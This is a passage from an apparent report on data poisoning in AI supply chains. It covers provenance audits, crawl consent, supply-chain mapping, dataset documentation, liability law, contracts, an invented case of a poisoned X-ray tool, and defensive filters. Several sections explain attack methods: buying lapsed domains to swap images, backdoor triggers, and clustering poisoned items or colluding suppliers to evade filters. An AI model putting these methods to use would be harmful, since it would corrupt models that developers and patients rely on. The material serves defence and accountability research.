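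Source records were also incomplete. About 7 per cent of the datasets drew on web pages that the dataset creators had not identified, and Mahari and colleagues write that the original sources are often lost after several rounds of repackaging. Longpre, Mahari and Chen (2024) published a peer-reviewed version of the audit as *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*.

The group later extended the work to 3,916 text, speech and video datasets in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024). They traced each dataset to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of code repositories, websites and papers. Only 25 per cent of the text datasets had non-commercial licences, but 99.8 per cent of the text, measured in tokens, was in datasets with at least one source that restricted commercial use. Often that source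 was a model from OpenAI or another company whose terms forbid using its output to build a competing model. Across all three kinds of data, more than 55 per cent of the content was in datasets whose licences were inconsistent with their sources' terms.

These figures matter for poisoning because they show how much information disappears when one person repackages another's data. A warning about an unreliable contributor could disappear the same way a licence condition does.

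The records for 15 per cent of the synthetic text datasets listed ChatGPT as the generator but omitted the version. ChatGPT has run on several models, so a buyer cannot tell from these records which one might have passed on hidden traits.

An investigator looking for poison would trace the data as the auditors did, from collection to dataset to original source. The audits suggest that this is often possible but takes a lot of manual work, and it tends to identify only the website the text came from. If that website is Wikipedia or Reddit, the investigator would also need a record of where each example came from to find out which account wrote the poisoned text.

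The auditors also relied on what creators reported about their own datasets. An attacker who publishes a dataset can give it a clear licence and a plausible list of sources, and it would look better in a licence audit than a poorly documented dataset published in good faith.

### Permission to crawl

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what not to fetch. The file has no legal force, but the major search engines obey it. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains used in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open datasets made from Common Crawl.

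The researchers chose the roughly 3,950 domains that supplied the most text and another 10,000 at random from the 10.1 million domains that appeared in all three datasets. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to track monthly changes in each site's rules between January 2016 and April 2024.

In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the text in the three datasets was from sites that completely blocked the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7 per cent. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year, and for news sites in that group from 3 to nearly 45 per cent.

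These figures overstate how much text had become unavailable to any one developer, because a site counted as restricted even if it blocked only one crawler. Among the largest domains in C4, 25.9 per cent of the text was on sites that blocked OpenAI's crawlers, and 13.3 per cent was on sites that blocked Common Crawl's.

Longpre and colleagues expect datasets that respect these rules to contain less text from news sites, forums and social media, and more from organisations' own pages and online shops. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the share of state-controlled outlets in FineWeb rose after independent broadcasters blocked crawlers.

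Anyone who wants to poison a model will leave their site open to every crawler. A developer who uses only consenting sites would therefore lose some clean text but no poisoned text, which would raise the poisoning rate. Losing 6 per cent of the clean text would increase a small poisoning rate by about 6 per cent. On a subject covered mainly by large news sites, losing 45 per cent would increase it by about 80 per cent. Even that increase might make little difference if the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

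### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, an index of five billion captioned pictures, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit organisation that published the index, withdrew it and issued a cleaned version in August 2024. By then many people had copies of the old index, and models trained on it were in use. Nobody has suggested that someone planted the links to corrupt a model, but an aggregator that discovered poisoned data would face a similar problem with copies and models already in use.

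Sheh and Geappen describe how a food recall works. A manufacturer marks each product with a batch number and records the batches of ingredients that went into it. If a product turns out to be contaminated, the manufacturer can trace the ingredient responsible and tell the supplier. The supplier then warns every other manufacturer that received the same batch, and they recall their products. This works because each firm knows whom it bought from and sold to.

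LAION could stop offering the index and announce the reason, but it had no list of everyone who held a copy. The closest substitute may be the server logs of Carlini and colleagues, who recorded requests for pictures on domains they had bought. Those logs contained IP addresses, which do not reliably identify a developer. They would also omit anyone who copied the pictures from someone else or adapted a finished model without downloading the index.

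A hosting platform may be better able to warn people who downloaded a poisoned dataset. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted downloads of models from Hugging Face at most once per user per day, so the platform can apparently tell many of its users apart. If it keeps similar records for datasets, it might be able to warn some of the people affected. An aggregator could also require people to register before downloading, though some would pass copies to people who hadn't registered.

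A recall of poisoned data would be easier than LAION's in one respect. Publishing links to illegal images would help people find them, whereas an aggregator could usually publish the addresses and hashes of poisoned items so that everyone could check for them. But unlike a manufacturer that destroys a contaminated product, a developer who removes poisoned items from a dataset still has a model that learned from them.

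### Which companies supply which

A map of who supplies whom would help an aggregator decide whom to warn. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues built one in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), using more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. They started with 36 model developers, searched for news of each one's deals month by month, and had a language model extract the relationships. The map covers about 9,700 organisations. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 relationships against the sources. Of these, 45 were correct in every detail they checked, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four.

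Some suppliers serve several competing developers. According to news reports from June 2025, Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data, had worked for Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A corrupt group of annotators at such a company could therefore poison the training data of several of the largest developers, unless the company kept a separate team for each customer.

To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues calculated each company's share, s_i, of all the recorded relationships and added up the squares:

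H = s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²

If ten companies had equal shares, H would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and 1/H would be 10. For unequal shares, 1/H is the number of companies with equal shares that would give the same concentration, so a lower number means fewer companies dominate.

| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Share of relationships held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies (1/H) |
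|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| All relationships between companies | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |

The supply of data is less concentrated than the supply of computing or models. An attacker who compromises one data supplier would probably reach fewer developers, but there are more suppliers to check.

These figures count reported relationships, so a contract for a million labelled examples counts the same as one for a hundred. Private contracts are missing, and developers that the press covers heavily appear to have more connections. About 80 per cent of the relationships, counted month by month, come from a single document.

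The map shows organisations rather than datasets, so it does not show how many models name their training data. In a study of Hugging Face by Longpre and colleagues, annotators looked up details, including data sources, for 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. The share of downloads that went to models whose training data was disclosed and available fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

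The share of models that name their datasets may differ from 39 per cent, because a few very popular models can change the share of downloads considerably and a developer can name a dataset without making it available. The figure also leaves out models that companies offer only through their own services.

Longpre and colleagues also found rapid growth in the use of models that someone other than the original developer has compressed, fine-tuned or repackaged. One group that does this, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. A warning about a poisoned dataset would have to pass from the original developer through whoever made the new version to the people who use it.

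### Documents that accompany a dataset

A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, what it is suitable for, and how they distribute and maintain it. A dataset card is usually a shorter summary that a site such as Hugging Face displays beside the files.

Both are written for people to read one at a time, which is impractical for a developer who combines hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues therefore built a tool that produces "data provenance cards", structured lists of sources, creators and licences. Someone who merges two collections can join their cards.

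An AI bill of materials lists a system's components in a format that software can read. Sheh and Geappen compare it to the ingredients list on a food packet, and compare a model card, which describes a model's performance and intended use, to the nutrition label. SPDX and CycloneDX, which began as formats for listing software components, now have fields for a model's training datasets, their provenance and licences, and checks that the files are intact. If developers filled these in, a program could find every listed model that used a withdrawn dataset. The British project TAIBOM aims to cover everything from training data to a system's results, but in 2025 it was still working on single neural networks.

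Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, add documents modelled on those that software engineers keep. One is a diary of how the creators built the dataset and what went wrong. Another is a maintenance plan that explains how they will find and correct errors. The plan also covers outside reports of faults and objections to items, so an outsider who discovered poisoned data would know whom to tell.

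The table below is a record for an invented web corpus that includes the hobbyist's beekeeping page. Suppose a developer learns that someone altered the page in March 2026.

| Field | Invented entry | Would it help after a poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pretraining English language models | No |
| Contents | 2 billion web pages | Only to estimate the size of the search |
| Licence | Open licence for the collection; each page keeps its own terms | No |
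| Original source | Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026 | Yes, it shows that the altered page could be included |
| Address and fetch time of each page | Stored beside the text | Yes, it identifies the page, its date and other pages from the same site |
| Location in the original archive | File name and position for each page | Yes, it lets someone retrieve the markup and tell the article from a comment |
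| Processing | Versions of all tools; newest of each group of near-copies kept | Yes, it helps explain why the altered copy replaced an older one |
| Hash of each page | Computed when the text was extracted | Partly, it reveals later changes and helps others find exact copies |
| Version | 1.2, released in July 2026, with a list of changes | Yes, developers can tell whether their copy is affected |
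| Distribution | Open download, no register of users | No, but a register would allow the aggregator to send warnings |
| Maintenance | Named contact, public list of corrections | Yes, it gives people somewhere to report the page and check for others |

A page's address and its location in the archive are the two most useful fields for finding it, and each page has its own. A datasheet describes the whole collection, so it could be complete without containing either. The aggregator has to store both fields with the data, and every later aggregator has to keep them.

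Hutchinson and colleagues argue that machine-learning datasets are often poorly documented, and that people do not track their versions as they would with software. They rely on earlier research and do not count how many records are complete. Mahari and colleagues' figures on missing licences are a more direct measure, though they cover only one field of the record. A licence is easier to record than the time each page was fetched, so the more useful fields are probably missing at least as often.

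Licence records have improved. Roughly 50 to 80 per cent of the datasets that Mahari and colleagues dated to before 2022 had no licence, compared with 12 per cent of those from 2023. Meanwhile, the Hugging Face figures show that downloads were shifting to models whose developers disclosed less about their data. Some laws require summaries of training data, but developers can otherwise largely choose what to disclose.

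A complete and accurate record still would not show that the beekeeping page was harmless. A stranger could have bought the domain and rewritten the text before the crawl, and the address, date and hash could all still be correct. Tamper-evident records would reveal later changes to these entries, but not whether the text was already poisoned when it was crawled. Once someone has found the poison by other means, the developer can use the record to look for more pages from the same site and give other developers a list of what to remove.

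## Who answers for poisoned data: interviews, law and contracts

An investigator with a complete record can trace the poison to the page it came from, but the record does not settle who should have caught it or who should pay for the harm. In interviews, people who build these systems often expect someone else to do the checking. The law puts most duties on the model developer and very few on the aggregator.

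### Whose job practitioners think it is

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Ten chose poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, more than chose any other, and none chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain. Each organisation could pick only one attack, so this result does not show that they trusted their suppliers. A financial firm that worried about poisoning gave Microsoft's chatbot Tay as its example.

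Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. Only five had a working knowledge of such attacks. Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow were protected against them, and one customer of a machine-learning service said it expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. The sample included ten cybersecurity firms and no start-ups, so other companies may have been even less prepared.

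Data faults can also take a long time to surface. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. Most of the faults they describe, in fields such as cancer detection and lending, were unintentional. Of the practitioners, 92 per cent had experienced a "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data causes harm later. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* compares cascades to a debt that builds up over time. By the time a model goes wrong, the people who collected the data may have finished their contract and moved on.

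For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 engineers and researchers from companies, universities and open-source projects about responsibility. Most acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they usually thought dealing with it was a job for the previous or next person in the chain. One engineer had assembled a translation demo from an open-source framework and existing models. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because others had built it, and he believed final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

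A student building cancer-detection software could not judge the limits of his dataset because he did not know how the X-ray machine had produced the images. Better documentation might not have helped him, since he lacked the knowledge to interpret it. Another engineer watched the training videos that a client had sent for an "object tracking" project. She saw garment workers on 15-hour shifts and realised that the system would monitor their breaks. Her team delayed the project until the client withdrew. She may have been the only person on the project to look closely at the data.

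Widder and Nafus asked about ethics in general and did not test whether any of these engineers would have caught poisoned data. But the same habit would leave poisoned data unchecked if the aggregator expected the developer to inspect it and the developer assumed the aggregator already had.

Newer surveys give little evidence on whether firms are better prepared. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) found that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no detectable difference. This survey had only 12 participants, some recruited at a 2023 conference, so its results cannot show a change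 since 2020.

Official expectations have changed more clearly. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, tells organisations to accept that any large dataset may contain adversarial content. Developers who train on a public dataset today would find it hard to claim that they had no warning of the risk.

### The accountability horizon

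In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) offer a structural explanation for the gaps. They use "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a participant cannot see. As in Hopkins and colleagues' model, that point is often only one or two steps away. Even within that range, a firm may know which company supplied a model but nothing about how that company trained it.

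With an index dataset, the developer can see every address but not whether a site has changed owners since the aggregator collected the link. The aggregator may not know who downloads its index, as LAION found when it withdrew LAION-5B.

The horizon makes it hard to assess risk in advance. A supplier cannot foresee every use of its product, and a customer cannot judge whether the product suits its purpose without knowing how the supplier made it. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between firms and requiring suppliers to find out more about their customers. Their paper does not measure how far any real firm can see, and most of its examples concern companies that rent out finished models.

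People also sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021), a study of 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency, one participant said that finding out who was accountable for a failure might require sensitive information that the people involved would refuse to share.

*No One to Blame* (2026), a review of research on AI accountability, distinguishes gaps in accountability between organisations from the technical difficulty of tracing an outcome through a system to its cause. Poisoning can involve both. Even a developer with every supplier's records might be unable to tell which item caused a wrong answer.

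### The case for holding the developer responsible

One response is to make the developer answer for all its training data, whoever supplied it. The developer chooses the data, earns money from the model and can test it before release. It can also buy insurance, pay for better records or refuse a dataset that has none. If it had to pay for every injury, it would have a reason to do these things, and its demands would press aggregators to improve. An injured person would not have to work out which of a dozen firms was at fault. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that blame is hard to assign when many people contribute to a system, and that this has already led to arguments for strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even if it took reasonable care.

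In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue against putting the whole burden on any one party, because that party would then be liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. A supplier may keep a risk confidential or be unaware of it, and some risks appear only when several firms' products work together. The researchers would leave the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI, such as a bank, but give others a share based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft, which develops and sells AI, helped fund the research.

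Their objection is weaker when a developer downloads a public dataset from an index without hashes, because the developer knows that it cannot check whether the pictures have changed, and it could choose another dataset. The objection is stronger when a labelling company conceals a subcontractor, or when each poisoned picture looks normal and has a correct label. Strict liability would still apply in those cases, because its purpose is to decide who bears the loss, and the developer may be able to insure against harm it cannot prevent.

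However, insurance may not be available. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn that strict liability could deter companies from deploying AI agents if there is no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Strict liability could also favour the largest developers, which can afford to run their own crawls and absorb a large claim.

If nobody accepts responsibility, each firm can plausibly blame another, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment. Firms do not always benefit from this, since a fault that began with a supplier can also damage their own reputations.

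### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as many used in medicine or hiring, to have suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. Article 10 requires suitable practices for managing that data, including attention to how it was collected and where it came from. It also requires the data to be as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. These duties fall on the "provider", the party that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

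An aggregator that only publishes data is not a provider under the EU AI Act. But Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must cover the information and help the provider needs. A company that sells training data might come under this rule, although the Act does not say whether a dataset counts as a component. For most kinds of component, the rule exempts suppliers who release them to the public under a free and open-source licence.

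Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft of the Act because a business that put someone else's AI to a new, high-risk use could become responsible for training it had not carried out. The final text keeps that transfer of responsibility but generally requires the original provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information. That information helps the new provider see what happened, but it does not change the data the original provider has already used.

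The high-risk duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover.

Article 53 covers developers of general-purpose models, including large language models. They must publish a summary of the content they trained on and keep technical documentation that covers the origin of their training data and how they selected and filtered it. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence must still publish the summary, but they need not keep the documentation unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk. The European Commission's template for the summary asks for the names of large public datasets and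 the main web domains that the developer scraped, but these names would not reveal that a domain had changed owners.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive governs compensation for injuries caused by defective products, expressly including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. Blycha and colleagues note that a court deciding whether a product is defective considers how people can reasonably be expected to use it and whether it can keep learning after it is sold.

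The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable too, and a component need not be a physical object. It is unclear whether training data counts as one. According to the directive's introductory text, information is not a product, so an aggregator could argue that a list of links and captions is only information. An injured person could reply that the developer built the data into the model, as a carmaker builds a part into a car.

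California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI available to Californians must post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners of the data, when the developers collected it, and whether they cleaned or modified it. The law does not require them to check the data for poisoning. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies such a system.

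| Law | Whom it binds | Is an aggregator covered? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Not directly, though a paid supplier may need an agreement with the provider | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | No | Since August 2025 for new models; from August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
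| Revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products and components, and some importers and sellers | Unclear | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | No | Since January 2026 |

An aggregator that also trains and releases a model takes on the developer's duties for that model. Other laws, such as privacy and copyright law, can apply to aggregators, but they do not require aggregators to protect a model's users from poisoned data.

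Ordinary negligence law can fill some of the gaps, since it applies to anyone who owes another person a duty of care. Blycha and colleagues point out that, under established case law, a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. A developer could therefore be liable without having foreseen which domain a stranger would buy.

Blycha and colleagues also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case may affect how much care courts expect from developers, although it does not concern poisoned data.

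### Official guidance

Government guidance covers aggregators more directly than these laws do, but it is voluntary. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*. It describes the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues measured, in which an attacker buys expired domains or times edits to come before a snapshot. The agencies advise aggregators to publish a cryptographic hash of every item in an index, and developers to check the hashes when they download the data.

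The US standards agency NIST published a revised taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, in March 2025. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, such as control over training data or over the model itself. It treats data poisoning of generative AI as a supply-chain attack. It recommends hash checks, but notes that they may not be practical for some very large datasets.

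An injured person could still cite guidance in court as evidence of what a careful developer or aggregator would have done. But several download tools ignored the hashes that came with datasets, so a developer who used one might wrongly believe it had followed the guidance.

### What a contract can shift

A contract can give a developer rights that the law does not. Suppose a developer pays a company for 100,000 labelled medical images, and some of them turn out to be poisoned. Three kinds of contract term would help the developer.

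- In a warranty, the supplier promises that something is true. It might promise that it collected every image from a named hospital and has not changed the files since. If this is false, the developer can claim damages.
- An audit right lets the developer inspect the supplier's records, security and staff checks. It may not reach a subcontractor unless the supplier's own contracts allow this.
- In an indemnity, the supplier agrees to cover certain losses, such as claims by people whom the model harms.

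The wording of the supplier's promise determines how much protection the developer gets. A supplier might readily promise that it knows of no tampering, but that promise holds even if an annotator poisoned the data without the supplier's knowledge. A promise that no tampering took place shifts more of the risk to the supplier, so a careful supplier would charge more for it or refuse to make it.

Contracts also commonly cap what a supplier has to pay. If the cap is the $500,000 price of the data and retraining the model costs $5 million, the developer bears at least $4.5 million of the loss. An unlimited indemnity is worth little if the supplier has no money or insurance. A more useful term might require the supplier to keep the original files and a record of each annotator's identity, and to report a suspected attack within a few days. These records could help the developer limit the harm,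 whereas compensation arrives only after the harm has occurred.

The stronger party usually writes the terms. Cobbe and colleagues observe that large AI companies offer smaller customers standard contracts that disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use their services. Gilbert + Tobin's *AI in your supply chain*, a law firm's commentary on their paper, says that divided responsibility has long been a problem in technology contracts. A large developer that buys from a small labelling firm can more easily demand warranties, but the labelling firm may be unable to honour them.

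Free public datasets normally come without any of these protections. LAION released the links and captions of LAION-400M under a standard Creative Commons licence, which offers the material "as-is" and disclaims warranties. This is understandable, since a volunteer group that earns nothing from an index could not afford to compensate every company that uses the index, even if the group had promised that the links were safe.

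Hutchinson and colleagues propose naming one owner for a dataset's requirements and another for its design, as well as a maintainer, an adversarial tester and a funder. A free dataset may have none of these people once the project that produced it ends. A developer that relies on the dataset could pay someone to maintain it and compute its hashes, which might cost less than an indemnity from a commercial supplier.

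### A lapsed domain and a missed tumour

The following case is invented. In 2023 a university group publishes a free index of 10 million links to medical pictures with captions, but no hashes. One of the domains belongs to a clinic, which closes in 2025 and lets the registration lapse. A stranger buys the domain, looks up its captions in the index, and replaces 1,000 pictures captioned "normal chest X-ray" with X-rays that show tumours and have a small mark in one corner.

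In 2026 a developer downloads the collection and trains a diagnostic tool. The poisoned pictures make up 0.01 per cent of the data. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiment used the same share, but it does not show that the attack would work on a medical tool. In January 2027 the developer sells the tool to a hospital in the EU. One of the hospital's machines happens to print a similar mark on its X-rays, and a doctor using the tool gets a "healthy" result for a patient with a tumour.

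| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | What it might owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | That it had given up the domain, but probably not that the index linked to it | Renewed the domain | Probably nothing, since it had no general duty to keep a website |
| Stranger | That the pictures no longer matched their captions | Refrained from the attack | Damages and perhaps criminal penalties, if anyone can identify the stranger and prove intent |
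| Aggregator | That web addresses change hands, but not that this one had | Published hashes in 2023 and rechecked the domains | Possibly damages for negligence, if a court finds that it owed the patient a duty of care |
| Developer | That the index had no hashes | Chosen other data, checked when each domain was last registered, and tested the tool on X-rays from many machines | Compensation to the patient, and perhaps a refund or damages to the hospital |
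| Hospital | How its own machines marked X-rays, but not what was in the training data | Tested the tool on its own X-rays and had a doctor read each one independently | Compensation to the patient if its care was negligent |

The patient's strongest claim is probably against the developer under the Product Liability Directive. The patient does not need to find the poisoned pictures, because a diagnostic tool that misses tumours whenever a common mark is present is arguably defective whatever the cause. The developer would not owe the patient less because a stranger contributed to the harm, and it could not use a contract with the hospital to exclude or limit the claim.

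The developer could argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and most EU countries are likely to allow this defence, but it looks weak here. The developer could point out that there were no hashes to check and that the tool performed well on ordinary tests. But Carlini and colleagues had described the attack in 2023, CISA and its partners had issued their warning by 2025, and tests on X-rays from different hospitals might have exposed the fault.

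Article 15 of the AI Act would not help the patient, because its duties would not yet apply to the tool. EU medical device rules already require manufacturers to manage risks and protect their software, and a breach of those rules could support the claim.

The directive compensates only individuals, so the hospital could not use it to recover the cost of rechecking thousands of X-rays. It would have to rely on its contract with the developer, which might limit damages to the price of the tool. If the hospital had also been negligent, the patient could claim against both the hospital and the developer.

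A negligence claim against the aggregator would depend partly on the cost of taking more care. Some American courts compare the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm without it, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose the harm would cost $20 million and hashing the pictures would have cost the aggregator only $5,000, because it was already downloading them to check the captions. Failing to hash them would then be negligent if the chance of harm was above 1 in 4,000. If the developer would have had to spend $200,000 to investigate every domain, its threshold would be 1 in 100. Nobody has measured the real probability, so a court would have to estimate it from expert evidence. European courts do not generally use this formula, but many also weigh the risk against the cost of avoiding it.

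Even a careless aggregator might not have to pay. It did not know the patient, the hospital or the developer, and the stranger's deliberate act came between its mistake and the injury. Its licence disclaimed warranties to the developer, though this would not necessarily defeat a claim by the patient, who never agreed to the licence.

The developer might therefore compensate the patient and be unable to recover the money from anyone else. If it had bought the pictures from a company that warranted their origin and kept the original files, it could have claimed against that company, up to any cap in the contract. It would still need to prove that the files had changed, which would be difficult if it had deleted its own copies after training.

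## Tests of filtering data and of repairing trained models

A developer who trains on other people's data can try to remove poison before training, or look for its effects in the trained model and repair them. An aggregator can also filter the data, which would protect everyone who downloads the dataset. Inspecting or repairing a model requires access to it, so the developer usually does this, although anyone can if the developer publishes the parameters.

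The evidence for these methods is experimental. Unlike certified defences, they have no proof that they stop every attack below a stated size. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the attacker in the experiment knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

### Discarding unusual items

The simplest filters assume that poisoned items look different from clean ones. A filter for spam data might count the words in each email, work out the average counts for spam and for legitimate mail, and measure how far each email is from the average for its label. It then discards, say, the 5 per cent of emails that are farthest away. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested this filter and four others. Those four discard the items that:

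- are farthest from their class average along the line between the two averages, ignoring all other differences
- a model trained on the whole dataset fits worst
- depart most from the dataset's main patterns of variation
- are farthest from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

An aggregator or a developer could run any of these, since they need only the data and, in some cases, its labels.

A backdoor's poison may not look unusual in the raw data, because a stop sign with a sticker on it is mostly an ordinary stop sign. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that the difference becomes visible after training, in the features that the network computes from each picture. The network learns to respond strongly to the trigger, which moves the features of poisoned pictures away from those of clean ones. Their filter uses this effect:

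1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the training pictures with one label, compute their features and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
4. Give each picture the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², where R(x) is its features and R̄ is the average. This is the squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Discard the pictures with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned pictures expected. Repeat for every label.
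6. Train a new network on what is left.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures with a small trigger to a class of 5,000. In their main results, the backdoor worked on 74 to 99.9 per cent of test pictures with the trigger before filtering. After filtering and retraining, its success rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a clean network. In the worst case, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned pictures, but the success rate still fell from 74.2 to 2 per cent.

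The filter also discards clean pictures. If a developer expects up to 250 poisoned pictures but doesn't know which class they are in, the filter discards 375 from each of the ten classes, or about 7.5 per cent of the dataset. This barely affected accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The attackers in these tests could know the network's design and training method, but their attacks were not built to evade the filter. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the filter did much worse against a clean-label attack whose poisoned pictures do not show the trigger. In each test, 100 of the 800 pictures were poisoned, and the filter selected 135. A random selection of that size would contain about 17 poisoned pictures, but in most tests the filter found none, even though the researchers had specified which class to check.

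The underlying mathematics suggests that small amounts of poison are also harder to find. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the μ terms are the groups' average features, σ² is a limit on how much each group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At 5 per cent poison, the averages have to be about 11σ apart for the guarantee to hold. At 0.1 per cent, they have to be about 77σ apart. The filter may still work at smaller distances, but without a guarantee.

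Either party can run this filter, though an aggregator would have to train a model to do so. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on computer code rather than pictures. But the filter compares items that share a label, and most pretraining text has no labels.

### Attackers who know the filter

Koh and colleagues tested filters against an attacker who knows which filter the defender uses. The attacker also has the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, and wants to lower the model's overall accuracy.

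Some filters are easy to fool with a cluster of similar items. If the filter discards emails that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, the attacker can submit six nearly identical emails, and each will have five close neighbours. Other filters are less sensitive to clusters, so the attacker stays within their limits. If a filter discards every email more than 10 units from the class average, the attacker looks for the most harmful email within 10 units.

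By adding 3 per cent poisoned data, the attacks raised the error rate from 3 to 24 per cent for a spam filter and from 12 to 29 per cent for a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The five data filters had stopped all the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, so a test that used only those attacks would have made the filters look reliable.

The new attacks required more information than most outsiders would have, and they targeted simple linear classifiers rather than neural networks. They also concentrated the poison in a few distinct items, sometimes only two, so removing exact duplicates would weaken the attacks unless the attacker varied the copies slightly. Koh and colleagues also accept that a human expert might notice some of the poisoned items.

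### Leaving out one source at a time

These filters ignore where an item came from. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed using provenance, assuming that an attacker can usually corrupt only some of the sources. The developer groups the training data by source, such as a sensor or a user account, then trains the model with and without each group. If leaving a group out makes the model more accurate on a small set of trusted examples, the developer discards the group.

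Suppose a developer buys 200 labelled emails from each of five suppliers and has a trusted set of 400 emails. The accuracy figures below are invented.

| Supplier left out | Supplier D sends mislabelled emails | The same mislabelled emails are spread over all five suppliers | Supplier D plants a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 86% | 96% |
| A | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| B | 85% | 86% | 95% |
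| C | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| D | 96% | 86% | 95% |
| E | 85% | 86% | 95% |

In the first case, accuracy rises sharply when the developer leaves out D, so the developer discards D's emails. In the second, leaving out any supplier removes a fifth of both the poison and the clean data, so accuracy stays the same and the developer keeps everything. In the third, the trusted emails don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor doesn't affect accuracy, and leaving out D only removes useful data.

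Two corrupt suppliers can also protect each other. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, as in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, and each supplier contributes 250, the remaining data will still contain enough when the developer leaves out either supplier. The developer would miss the backdoor even with a test that included the trigger.

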